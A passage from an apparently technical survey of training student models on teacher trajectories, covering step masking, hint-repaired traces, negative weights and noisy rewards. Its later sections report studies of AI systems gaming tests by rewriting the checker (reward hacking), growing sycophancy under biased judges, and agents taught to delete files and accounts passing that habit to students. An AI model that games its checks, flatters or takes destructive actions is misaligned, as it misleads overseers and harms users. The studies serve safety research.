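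#### Labels from a critic

Slinko and colleagues gave every step of a successful run a weight of 1. For the failed runs, they used Claude Sonnet 4 as a critic, which cost $660 for 5,000 runs. The critic first works out the shortest correct solution it can. It then labels a step "good" if it belongs to that solution, "harmful" if it leads away from it, and "unnecessary" if it does neither. Harmful steps get a weight of 0 and all others get 1. They did not tell the critic whether the run passed its tests.

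On the 444 steps that the team labelled by hand, the critic caught only 28% of the harmful steps, and 60% of the steps it flagged were harmful. In the full dataset, it flagged 7.1% of the steps in failed runs. If 24% of the steps in those runs were harmful and 60% of the flags were right, masking removed about a sixth of the harmful steps, and about 21% of the remaining steps were still harmful.

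Masking raised the score from 28.5% to 32.2% when the students trained on successes and failures together, which is a surprisingly large gain for such a small change. The critic may catch the most damaging mistakes, or part of the gain may be luck. The comparison on failures alone, where masking raised the score by 1.2 points, is more reliable because it averages several training runs.

Training on successes plus masked failures also beat training on successes alone, by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). That lead is close to the typical difference between two random seeds, and the student trained on both had twice as many runs to learn from. Step weights therefore look clearly better than imitating whole failures, but their advantage over simple filtering is less certain.

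The critic had flagged 4.1% of the steps in the successful runs, and masking these as well lowered the score from 32.2% to 29.4%. In a successful run, a flag is more likely to be a false alarm or to mark a detour that helped the agent. A critic that compares every step with the shortest path will penalise exploration that a weaker model needs.

#### Labels from error messages and known answers

Error messages can be used to label bad steps without a critic. *SWE-Lego* (2026) searches the terminal output for errors and masks the steps that caused them, such as invalid function calls. It keeps steps whose errors appear while the agent is reproducing a bug or running tests, since errors are expected there. The masking improved results by over two points. *Let It Flow* (2025), which trains an agent model called ROME, sets the loss to zero for every turn that triggers a tool error. These rules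 rarely mistake a useful step for a bad one, but they miss valid commands based on a wrong diagnosis.

*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) scores each step by whether the agent uncovered a fact that the known fix depends on, using only evidence available at that point. The student never sees the fix, but the scorer can use it instead of guessing what a good solution would look like. The method gives useful training data even on hard bugs where the teacher's ordinary runs fail.

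#### Graded credit

Loupe, the video-planning agent from earlier sections, is trained with graded weights instead of a mask. A judge model gives every turn a starting credit of 1. It adds 0.2 to 0.4 for a focused search and 0.3 to 0.6 for combining evidence correctly. It subtracts 0.2 to 0.5 for vague or irrelevant tool use and 0.4 to 0.9 for unsupported facts. A bad turn usually keeps some credit, so the student still imitates it a little.

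The judge uses a checklist written for each request, which lists what the agent must establish without giving the answers. The judge scores a search before seeing its results, so a sensible query does not lose credit for finding nothing.

Zeng and colleagues tested plain and credit-weighted imitation on their own and as starting points for reinforcement learning.

| Training after imitation | Plain imitation | Credit-weighted imitation |
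|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 64.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, one reward per run | 65.4 | 66.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, credit per turn | 67.1 | 70.7 |

The video generator scored 32.8 without an agent. The full system raised that score by 37.9 points, of which plain imitation accounts for 29.2. Weighting leads plain imitation by 2.5 points. That lead shrinks to 0.7 after ordinary reinforcement learning, but grows to 3.5 when the later stage uses the same kind of credit as the weighting.

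Before reinforcement learning, the credit-weighted student did better than the plain one on accuracy, appearance and the order of events, but scored lower on visual quality (68.7 versus 71.0). The judge's checklist covers facts, appearances and timing, so the weighting gave no credit for visual quality.

### Problems with no successes

Step weights let a model learn from the sound early steps of a failed attempt. If the teacher never wrote a correct ending to a problem, though, reweighting can't add one, so a developer has to change the trajectories themselves.

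*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) did this for competition mathematics. The teacher model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, worked on 2,500 problems while a tutor model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared its progress with a reference solution. When the teacher stalled or gave a wrong solution, the program cut the trace back to the last useful paragraph and inserted a hint. The first hint might only name the next goal. If the teacher stayed stuck, later hints gave more help, up to carrying out the missing step.

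The tutor rewrote each hint in the teacher's style so that the finished trace read as one line of thought. The teacher still often ignored hints or ended its reasoning immediately, so the program blocked certain tokens for the 200 tokens after each hint. It blocked the end-of-reasoning token and words the teacher tended to use to change the subject, such as "wait" and "alternatively".

The teacher solved 768 problems without help and another 1,362 with hints, but failed to solve the remaining 370. Mahdavi and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on different sets of traces and tested it on 90 AIME problems and 45 proof problems. The model attempted each proof problem 32 times, and proofs were scored from 0 to 7.

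| Training set | Traces | AIME accuracy | Mean proof score | Proof attempts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unaided traces | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 |
| Unaided successes | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 |
| Successes and repaired traces | 2,130 | 61.5% | 1.21 | 25 |
| The same, minus defective traces | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |

Discarding the failures made almost no difference on AIME, although it removed 69% of the traces. Repairing the failures worked better than keeping or discarding them. Training on the final set beat training on the unaided successes by a statistically clear 4.6 points on AIME. It also led by 0.11 on the mean proof score, but the confidence interval just includes zero.

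The 121 defective traces either had damaged text, for example because the program had compressed them badly, or answered a different problem. Removing them raised AIME accuracy by 2.9 points, whereas removing 1,732 failed attempts from the unaided set had lowered it by 0.7 points. The comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that students are more sensitive to the form of a trace than to its final answer.

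Mahdavi and colleagues caution that a failure in their study is one stalled attempt and does not prove that the teacher could never solve the problem. With more attempts, the teacher might have solved some of the 1,362 problems unaided. The hints also drew on a stronger model and a reference solution, so they added knowledge that the other training sets lacked.

The student can also learn bad habits from hints. Hints make up only 3.5% to 4.6% of the training tokens, but they are so unlikely under the untrained student that they account for a fifth to a quarter of the initial loss. The trained student wrote similar hints to itself in 30.5% of its proof attempts. After Mahdavi and colleagues removed 219 traces that contained the strongest hints but no progress, the share of proof attempts that finished without intervention rose from 57% to 64%.

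*Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes a simpler repair, which builds training examples by joining wrong attempts to a correct one with short reflections on what went wrong. The paper reports consistent gains over filtering, but the method needs at least one correct attempt.

In *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*, Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher the right answer and asked it to revise its wrong traces. Correcting the traces gained almost nothing over leaving the wrong answers in. Average MMLU-Pro accuracy across three small students rose from 51.6% to 52.5% when they could think for 4,096 tokens, and fell from 52.8% to 52.7% when they could think for 2,048.

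If the teacher is available during training, it can correct the student's failures directly. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an attempt, the teacher gives its probabilities for each next token, and the student learns to match them. *ReNIO* (Lin, Chen and Zhang, 2026) found that training Qwen3-1.7B only on its wrong attempts beat training only on its right ones by 2.6 points, averaged over three mathematics competitions. The failed attempts are useful because they lead to situations where the student needs correction. The student doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes, because the teacher gives them low probability. Like iw-SFT, the method requires the teacher's token probabilities.

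## Can a bad trajectory be given a negative weight?

Giving a trajectory a negative weight teaches the student to avoid it. But the loss then has no minimum, so long training can ruin the student unless the penalty shrinks as the student becomes less likely to produce that trajectory. When the penalty is kept under control, learning from failures has outperformed training on successes alone in several mathematics experiments.

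### What a negative weight adds

With non-negative weights, a developer can at most exclude a failed trajectory from training. Its probability then falls only as successful trajectories for the same prompt become more likely. If all four of an agent's runs on a bug edit the wrong file, filtering out failures removes the prompt entirely, and the student may keep editing the wrong file. Giving each run a weight of −1 trains the student against doing so.

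Le Roux and colleagues add that training on successes alone keeps the student closer to the teacher. This limits how far it can improve before the developer has to collect new data.

### Why the loss has no minimum

A trajectory with a weight of −1 adds log π(τ) to the loss, where π(τ) is the probability the student gives the trajectory. This term is −4.6 at a probability of 1% and −13.8 at one in a million, and it has no lower limit. Training can therefore lower the loss indefinitely by making a single failed trajectory less and less likely.

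A negative weight pushes harder against a failure as the failure becomes less likely. A language model computes a raw score (a logit) for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. A training step changes the chosen option's logit in proportion to w(1 − p), where w is the trajectory's weight and p is the option's probability. The push therefore fades as a positive weight drives p toward 1, but grows as a negative weight drives p toward zero. Reinforcement learning on the student's own outputs avoids this problem because the student rarely generates low-probability trajectories, whereas training on a fixed dataset repeats the same failure on every pass.

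The reward-tilted target also disappears, since it would need negative probabilities. Le Roux and colleagues show that the loss splits into two divergences:

loss = constant + A × KL(q⁺‖π) − B × KL(q⁻‖π)

Here q⁺ and q⁻ are the teacher's successes and failures, reweighted by the size of their rewards, and A and B are positive constants. The first divergence is smallest when the student matches q⁺. The second can grow without bound, and it doesn't specify what the student should move towards instead. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) likewise describes the negative objective as having no learning target.

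### Where the probability goes

Suppose the student has four options for its next step, and one update trains against option D with a step size of 1. The update lowers D's logit by 0.95 and raises each other option's logit by that option's probability.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60.0% | 25.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| After | 70.8% | 20.8% | 7.2% | 1.3% |

D loses 3.7 percentage points, but A gains 10.8 because B and C also lose probability. If C is the correct step, penalising the mistake has made the correct step less likely.

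When training penalises one option, the most likely of the other options always gains probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect, and it is worse when the penalised option was already unlikely. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences. A penalty is therefore most useful when the student model's most likely alternative is good.

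Successes and failures also share much of their wording and reasoning. *ResRL* (2026) links the falling probability of correct responses to interference between gradients from failures and gradients from successes.

### Standardised rewards

SWiFt, the standardised method from Mukherjee and colleagues, produces negative weights automatically. It samples three conversations per task and divides by 2 instead of 3 when computing their variance.

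| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.01 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0/0 |

The first two rows get the same weights, although the scores in the second differ by only 0.01, which could easily be noise in the judging. The student still learns to avoid the conversation that scored 0.90 as strongly as the one that scored 0.2. It also imitates the conversation that scored 0.3 as strongly as the perfect one.

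Adding a small constant to the standard deviation reduces the problem. With a constant of 0.1, the outer weights are ±0.8 in the first row and ±0.09 in the second. When all the rewards are equal, the constant also makes the weights 0 instead of 0/0. Without it, the code has to skip ties explicitly, and rounding can make it miss them. For example, in double-precision arithmetic, the computed mean of three rewards of 0.7 is slightly below 0.7, so without the constant each conversation gets a weight of about 0.82.

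The weights for a prompt add up to zero, so their effects cancel out on any text that all three conversations share. Where the conversations differ, the positive and negative contributions can be unequal in size. *ASymPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with delayed data, traces instability to successes and failures whose log-probabilities differ in scale. If the average loss per token is 0.2 on a success and 2 on a failure, weights of 1 and −1 contribute 0.2 and −2, so the failure dominates the loss.

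#### What Lemma 3 guarantees

The lower bound behind ReFit uses the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, where u is the ratio π/μ. Multiplying by a negative weight reverses the inequality, so the objective overstates the benefit for failed trajectories.

If a failure has a weight of −1 and the student cuts its probability to a tenth of the teacher's, the true term improves by 0.9 and SWiFt's by 2.3. At a thousandth, the improvements are 0.999 and 6.9, so SWiFt's objective keeps rising even when the true term can barely improve further.

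Lemma 3 therefore limits only the size of the gap between the expected standardised reward and SWiFt's objective. The gap is at most

|C₁| + b × max(u − 1 − log u)

where C₁ does not depend on the student and b is the largest size a reward can have. The maximum covers every trajectory and every policy the student could adopt. The expression in brackets is 0 at u = 1, 6.7 at u = 10 and 5.9 at u = 0.001, and it grows without limit as u approaches zero. If the student can make a trajectory's probability arbitrarily small, the lemma guarantees nothing.

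SWiFt still did well in the experiments described earlier. It trained for only one pass over a small dataset, which may have been too little training for the unlimited term to cause damage.

### Penalties that fade

Tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR), the method from Le Roux and colleagues, keeps failures in the data but reduces their weight as the student abandons them. A success has weight R. A failure has weight

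R × min(π/μ, 1)

If the student is a tenth as likely as the teacher to write a failed trajectory, the penalty falls to a tenth of its full size. Le Roux and colleagues proved that scaling the penalty by this ratio keeps the objective bounded, and that the objective would become unbounded again if the ratio had any fixed minimum above zero. They leave the ratio out for successful trajectories because a good one that the student rarely writes would otherwise have almost no weight.

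One test of TOPR used GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems. Llama 3 8B wrote 16 solutions to each of 7,473 problems, then trained on them for one epoch, with a reward of 1 for correct solutions and −1 for incorrect ones. With fixed negative weights, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and most of the final outputs lacked the phrase "The answer is", which the grader needed. Training on successes alone was stable but reached substantially lower accuracy than TOPR, according to the published curves. TOPR's advantage came from problems that the model trained on successes alone solved rarely or never. On the harder MATH problems, TOPR almost doubled the original model's accuracy.

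Removing the failures also removed about a third of the examples, so the student trained on successes probably made fewer updates. Training it for longer would show how much of the gap is due to fewer updates.

TOPR worked best when successes had 10% to 20% of the total weight. If half the runs succeed, weights of 0.3 for successes and −1.7 for failures give successes a 15% share. In a test with several rounds of training, the team kept one success per problem and filled the rest of the batch with failures. This method reached 79.6% on GSM8K, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. It helped less in early rounds on MATH, where successes were scarce.

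Computing the ratio requires the teacher's probabilities, which were available because the teacher was the student's starting model. Le Roux and colleagues expect numerical difficulties with a different teacher. Long trajectories may also be a problem. If the student lowers every token's probability by 0.1% over a failed trajectory of 21,000 tokens, the ratio falls below one in a billion. The failure has practically no influence at that weight, so TOPR in effect trains only on successes.

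*NFT* (2025) makes the penalty fade in another way. It treats the old model as a mixture of a policy that succeeds and a policy that fails:

r π⁺ + (1 − r) π⁻ = π_old

where r is the success rate on the prompt. Training fits π⁻ to the failures by maximum likelihood, and the equation converts this into a lower probability under π⁺, the model the developer wants. Differentiating gives a penalty of ru/(1 − ru), with u = π⁺/π_old, which goes to zero as the failure disappears.

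*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reweights trajectories using a forecast of the student's future probabilities, which limits excessive penalties on failures that resemble successes. The method matched online reinforcement learning at equal compute and much lower training cost.

#### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Cao and colleagues studied which signed weights leave the best policy unchanged once training reaches it. Rewards minus a baseline generally keep changing the policy even then. Within the family of updates studied, avoiding this requires either the full importance ratio or a KL penalty with the right baseline.

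The KL penalty replaces each reward R with R − β log(π/π₀), where π₀ is the reference model, and the weight is this adjusted reward minus the group's mean. Suppose π₀ is the teacher, success and failure are equally likely under it and earn rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 0.5. When the student reaches a success rate of 88%, both adjusted rewards are 0.72, so both weights are zero and training stops. Exponential weighting has the same target success rate, so a loss with negative weights can produce the same result as one without them.

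As with DRIFT, the argument holds only if all the randomness comes from the model. Otherwise, the weights are generally not zero at the best policy.

### Smaller penalties

A developer without the teacher's probabilities can give failures negative weights that are smaller in size than the positive weights on successes. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) uses the weight R − V, where R is the trajectory's reward and V is a chosen baseline. With rewards of 0 and 1, V = 0.5 gives weights of −0.5 and 0.5, while V = 0.2 gives −0.2 and 0.8. The method is guaranteed to improve on the teacher when V is no higher than the teacher's expected reward. Lowering V is the same as adding a constant to every reward, which mixes in plain imitation, as *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) also shows.

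Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, tested smaller penalties with a separate, stronger teacher. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 78,000 correct traces, then on 53,000 pairs, each containing a correct and an incorrect trace for the same problem. In this second stage, they weighted the average per-token log-likelihood of the correct trace by 1 and that of the incorrect trace by −α.

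With α = 1 and a high learning rate, the model learned quickly and then collapsed, and the probabilities of both correct and incorrect traces fell sharply. With α = 0.8 and the same learning rate, it stayed stable for the whole epoch. α values of 0.2 and 0.5 gave lower peak scores.

| Training | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Correct traces, 3 epochs | 41.9 |
| The same, then pairs with α = 1 and a lower learning rate | 47.7 |
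| The same, then pairs with α = 0.8 | 48.3 |
| Correct traces, 5 epochs | 45.8 |
| The same, then pairs with α = 0.8 | 49.5 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, where penalising failures adds 3.7 points, because imitation alone had stopped improving after about five epochs. The choice between 0.8 and 1 matters much less for the score, since the gap of 0.6 points is close to the margin of error and Xu and colleagues picked the best checkpoint of each run. The main benefit of 0.8 is that it allows a higher learning rate. The loss still has no minimum, so longer training could cause a collapse.

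Between the last two rows, the share of problems that the student solved at least once in 16 attempts rose on four of the five benchmarks and fell from 95.6% to 95.0% on MATH-500. This share should have fallen if the penalty had only shifted probability toward solutions that the student already favoured.

### Penalising the wrong step

A negative weight on a whole trajectory trains the student away from its good steps as well as its bad ones, and the good steps are often the majority.

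Successful trajectories have the opposite problem because they can contain bad steps. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024), Setlur, Garg and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then had a student write more correct solutions to a fixed set of problems. Adding more of these to the training data eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made the student worse. The filter checked only final answers, so solutions with irrelevant or wrong steps passed, and the student learned those steps too. To test this explanation, they inserted misleading steps into correct solutions. A student trained on the altered solutions did worse than the model that had written the original solutions.

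Their remedy uses failures to find the step that matters:

1. The student writes an incorrect solution.
2. It completes the solution several times from each intermediate step, which gives an estimate of the chance of success from that point.
3. The program finds the first step after which the completions tend to fail.
4. Training pairs a correct solution with the incorrect one, cut off after that step, and raises the probability of the first relative to the second.

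The last stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), whose gradient shrinks as the gap between the two probabilities grows. Setlur and colleagues proved that, with ideal pairs, DPO is equivalent to imitating each step with weight exp(A/β), where A is how much the step changes the chance of success. A student can therefore learn what to avoid from failures, because they improve the estimates of A, even though the weights in the equivalent loss are always positive.

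The method performed as well as imitation trained on about eight times as much synthetic data. The improvement in accuracy is smaller than that suggests, because imitation gains little from more data. Based on the scaling trends in the same study, eight times the data reduces the error rate by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The extra completions also require compute.

Pairing whole correct and incorrect solutions did no better than imitation in these experiments. Xu and colleagues did see gains from whole traces, so the outcome may depend on the data and tuning. The choice of failures also matters. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that models learn much more from plausible wrong answers than from other wrong answers, and *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write plausible ones.

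Estimates of a step's value can also be wrong. On a toy path-finding task, the per-step method sharply reduced test errors when it started from a lightly trained student, but failed when the student had memorised its training data. The memorised answers made bad steps look successful, so further training reinforced those steps.

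## What does the student learn when the reward is noisy or wrong?

Reward weighting strengthens whatever comes with a high score. The student therefore learns to take risks that scored well by luck, and to produce whatever a biased judge favors. A trait that the reward doesn't measure should be as common in the student as in the teacher, unless it tends to accompany success. Experiments have found that such traits can remain after trajectories are filtered by outcome, and that some become more common in the student than in the teacher.

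### Luck

Suppose a teacher chooses equally often between a safe action and a gamble. The safe action always earns a reward of 0.6. The gamble earns 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.4. The table compares the average reward in the weighted training data with what a student would earn on average if it chose the two actions in the same proportions as that data.

| Weights | Safe | Gamble | Reward in the weighted data | Reward the student earns |
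|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linear | 60% | 40% | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 52% | 48% | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Exponential, β = 0.2 | 25% | 75% | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Filtered (0.6 or more) | 71% | 29% | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Filtered (1 only) | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The weighting schemes whose data looks best produce the worst students. Linear weights favour the safe action because an action's average weight is its average reward. Exponential weights favour the gamble whenever β is below about 0.6. At β = 0.2, for example, a winning gamble has seven times the weight of a safe choice, which more than makes up for the gambles that lose.

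Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, studied the same problem in return-conditioned models. These models learn to predict an action from the situation and the total reward that followed, and the developer then specifies a high reward. Specifying a reward of 1 amounts to imitating only the trajectories that earned 1. In one example, a teacher chooses equally often among three actions. One always earns 1, and a second earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall. With the reward set to 1, the model picks the second action a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data does not help, because the selected trajectories include the second action's wins and none of its losses.

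Their remedy, ESPER, sorts trajectories into groups so that knowing a trajectory's group does not help predict the environment's random events. It then replaces each trajectory's reward with its group's average. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, ESPER scored 1.0 on the gambling task, 0.99 on Connect Four against a somewhat random opponent, and 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048. Conditioning on the raw reward scored −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57.

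Paster and colleagues point out that most standard benchmarks, such as simulated robot locomotion, don't expose this weakness because they are almost deterministic. Much of the evidence for graded weights in earlier sections comes from such robots, so we can infer little from it about tasks where chance matters more.

Repeating the procedure may not correct the error. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, proved that a repeated form of return-conditioned training can fail to reach the best policy in a wide class of environments with randomness. The proof assumes no limits on data or model size, so neither limit causes the failure. Their earlier proof that repeated linear weighting converges avoids this problem because it uses each action's expected return. Mu and colleagues avoid it in DRIFT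 by assuming deterministic transitions and a fixed feedback message.

Random errors in a judge's scores cancel out over many trajectories if the weights are linear, but not if they are exponential. With exponential weights, roughly normal errors with standard deviation σ multiply the average weight by exp(σ²/2β²), which has the same effect as adding σ²/2β to the reward. Suppose a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 on long answers and 0.1 on short ones. At β = 0.2, long answers then get on average 2.7 times the weight of equally good short ones, because the judge scores them less consistently.

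### A judge that rewards the wrong trait

Suppose 30% of a teacher's trajectories flatter the user, and a judge scores these 0.7 on average and the rest 0.5. Flattery then makes up 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 of the total linear weight of 0.56, or 37.5%. If the student becomes the next teacher and the average scores stay the same, each round multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.4. The exponential rows below assume that all flattering trajectories score exactly 0.7 and all others exactly 0.5.

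| Weights | Flattery after one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (plain imitation) | 30% | 30% |
| Linear | 37.5% | 70% |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 34% | 54% |
| Exponential, β = 0.2 | 54% | 98% |

Filtering gives the same result as linear weights if the judge passes 70% of flattering answers and 50% of the others. The judge's average score rises in every round, so it can't reveal the problem. Similarly, in MathDial, the judge gave its highest score to the least accurate trained model.

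Automatic tests can also reward the wrong trait. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa, Khan and colleagues gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that checks the answer in another. A model could edit both files, so it could pass by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the check. Passing a test without doing the task is called reward hacking. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 16,000 solutions, and the team kept the 15,599 that passed, about 1.2% of which were hacks.

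After imitating the filtered set, the students almost never hacked. The team then trained them with reinforcement learning, using the same flawed test as the reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking 96% of the time, almost always by rewriting the check. It had not learned to hack when it was trained with reinforcement learning without imitating the filtered set first. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, so the outcome depends on the student.

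Two controls support the explanation that the hacks in the imitation data caused this. When the team kept the dataset at 2,000 trajectories and varied the share of hacks from 5% to 20%, smaller students began hacking later at 5% than at higher shares. When the team removed every hack before imitation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly hacked during the same reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other remedy they tried.

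Repeated filtering on the same test could amplify hacking too. If hacks always pass and honest attempts pass half the time, each round doubles the odds of a hack. Hacks that start at 1.2% of attempts would then make up 61% after seven rounds.

### Sound answers with unsound reasoning

A reward for the final answer doesn't measure the reasoning before it. By the covariance formula, a trait uncorrelated with the weights should appear in the target as often as in the teacher's output. But a student can fall short of the target in ways the reward doesn't measure.

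Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, found this in medicine. They trained Qwen3-8B by plain imitation on a DeepSeek model's reasoning about medical exam questions. A judge model, told to ignore tone and confidence, then checked individual reasoning steps for factual errors.

| | Before training | After training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one answer | 72.9% | 76.3% | — |
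| Accuracy, most common of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.4% | — |
| Steps with errors | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Steps with errors, both students correct | 22.1% | 37.5% | — |

The last row covers the 784 questions that the model answered correctly both before and after training. The trained model wrote shorter explanations, but wrong steps per question rose from about 2.4 to 3.2.

The student made these errors far more often than the teacher did. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the student learned to write like an expert without the knowledge to get each claim right. If so, weighting the teacher's trajectories by their answers would not fix the problem. Filtering the student's own correct answers to train another model would not fix it either, since over a third of the steps in those answers contain errors.

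The exact error rates depend on the judge, but the increase persisted when the judge could not see the right answer (28.8% to 46.2%). It also persisted when the same judge model first rewrote the steps to swap the two writing styles, although that check was not fully independent. A clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing their source also found more errors after training (40.7% against 27.4%). But errors did not increase on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and the much weaker Mistral-7B made fewer medical errors after training. Jiang and colleagues did not train a student on filtered traces, so their point about filtering is an inference from the test answers.

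In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested whether bad reasoning harms the answers. They trained students on questions about short texts. In the training data, the reasoning before each answer named the type of question and the relevant facts, and the researchers used rules to make it either correct or deliberately wrong. The final answer was always right, so an outcome filter would accept both versions. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

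| Dataset and student | Answers only | Correct reasoning | Wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

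Training on correct reasoning led to better answers than training on wrong reasoning in four of the seven comparisons and worse answers in three. But the students did copy the errors. On CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B identified the type of question correctly 47% of the time after training on correct reasoning and 20% after wrong reasoning. Answer accuracy doesn't show whether a student has learned sound reasoning. The experiment used short, formulaic traces, so its results may not apply to long mathematical arguments.

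### Filtering out every bad outcome

A filter that judges every outcome correctly can still leave a bad tendency in the data. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. A system prompt told it to pass the tests even if that meant writing a special case for the wrong one, and it did so 28% of the time. They kept only honest solutions, checked them with a judge model and by hand, and trained GPT-4o-mini on them without the system prompt.

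The trained model hacked more often than before on new problems of the same kind. A control model trained on honest solutions with the original prompt left in place hacked less often. The increase probably came from the reasoning that accompanied the honest code. Half of the traces mentioned the test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. The student was trained without the system prompt that would account for this attention to the tests, so it learned to think about them unprompted.

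Readers of the post raised several objections:

- The filter might have removed the problems where hacking is most natural. Azarbal and colleagues replied that they sampled ten solutions per problem, so they could often find an honest one even where hacking was common.
- The judge might have missed some hacks. Azarbal and colleagues had found two or three by hand and removed them, and they saw the same effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.
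- Nobody had trained a model on the code without the reasoning. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this would be a valuable test. Until someone runs it, the role of the reasoning remains a plausible explanation.

The effect also depends on the student. The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. In every model, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. The final dataset had only 146 examples. Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

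Azarbal later reversed the method to use it as a safeguard. The model generates outputs under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them under a more permissive prompt.

### Hidden traits in filtered data

A student can pick up a teacher's trait from text that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a system prompt makes the teacher obsessed with cats, and the teacher then continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes everything except correctly formatted numbers. A student trained on the lists by plain imitation becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

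Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. It depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters, and on the size of that add-on, called its rank. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512. Even at rank 32, the rate fell to 12.9% when they removed the system prompt used in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

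Other work from 2026 found the effect in more kinds of data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in all eight new fine-tuning tasks it tested. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found it in faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. A preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. That paper's evidence comes only from students and teachers that share a base model.

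In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher agent to delete files and accounts when it had milder options, then had it write 400 trajectories for 60 safe tasks. They discarded every trajectory that mentioned deletion or anything similar, and trained students on the rest. They recorded the first significant action in each run, and whether the run destroyed anything, in a simulated environment where tool calls took effect.

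| Student | Destructive action first | Runs that destroyed something |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Control, teacher trained on random tasks | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Control, teacher trained on reversible actions | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The controls matter because imitation alone can make an agent act more hastily. In a simpler test where agents had to commit to a plan at once, the student of the deleting teacher chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model, but the random-task control also rose to 16.4%. Results in that test varied widely between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8%.

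The filter may itself have passed information to the student. It removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's trajectories, and many of the prompts with them, so the mix of remaining tasks could reflect the teacher's habit. Checking each remaining trajectory would not reveal this. Filtering can't be the whole explanation, since larger models lost few trajectories to it and still passed on the habit. Dang and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so it is unclear whether the habit would also transfer with full fine-tuning.

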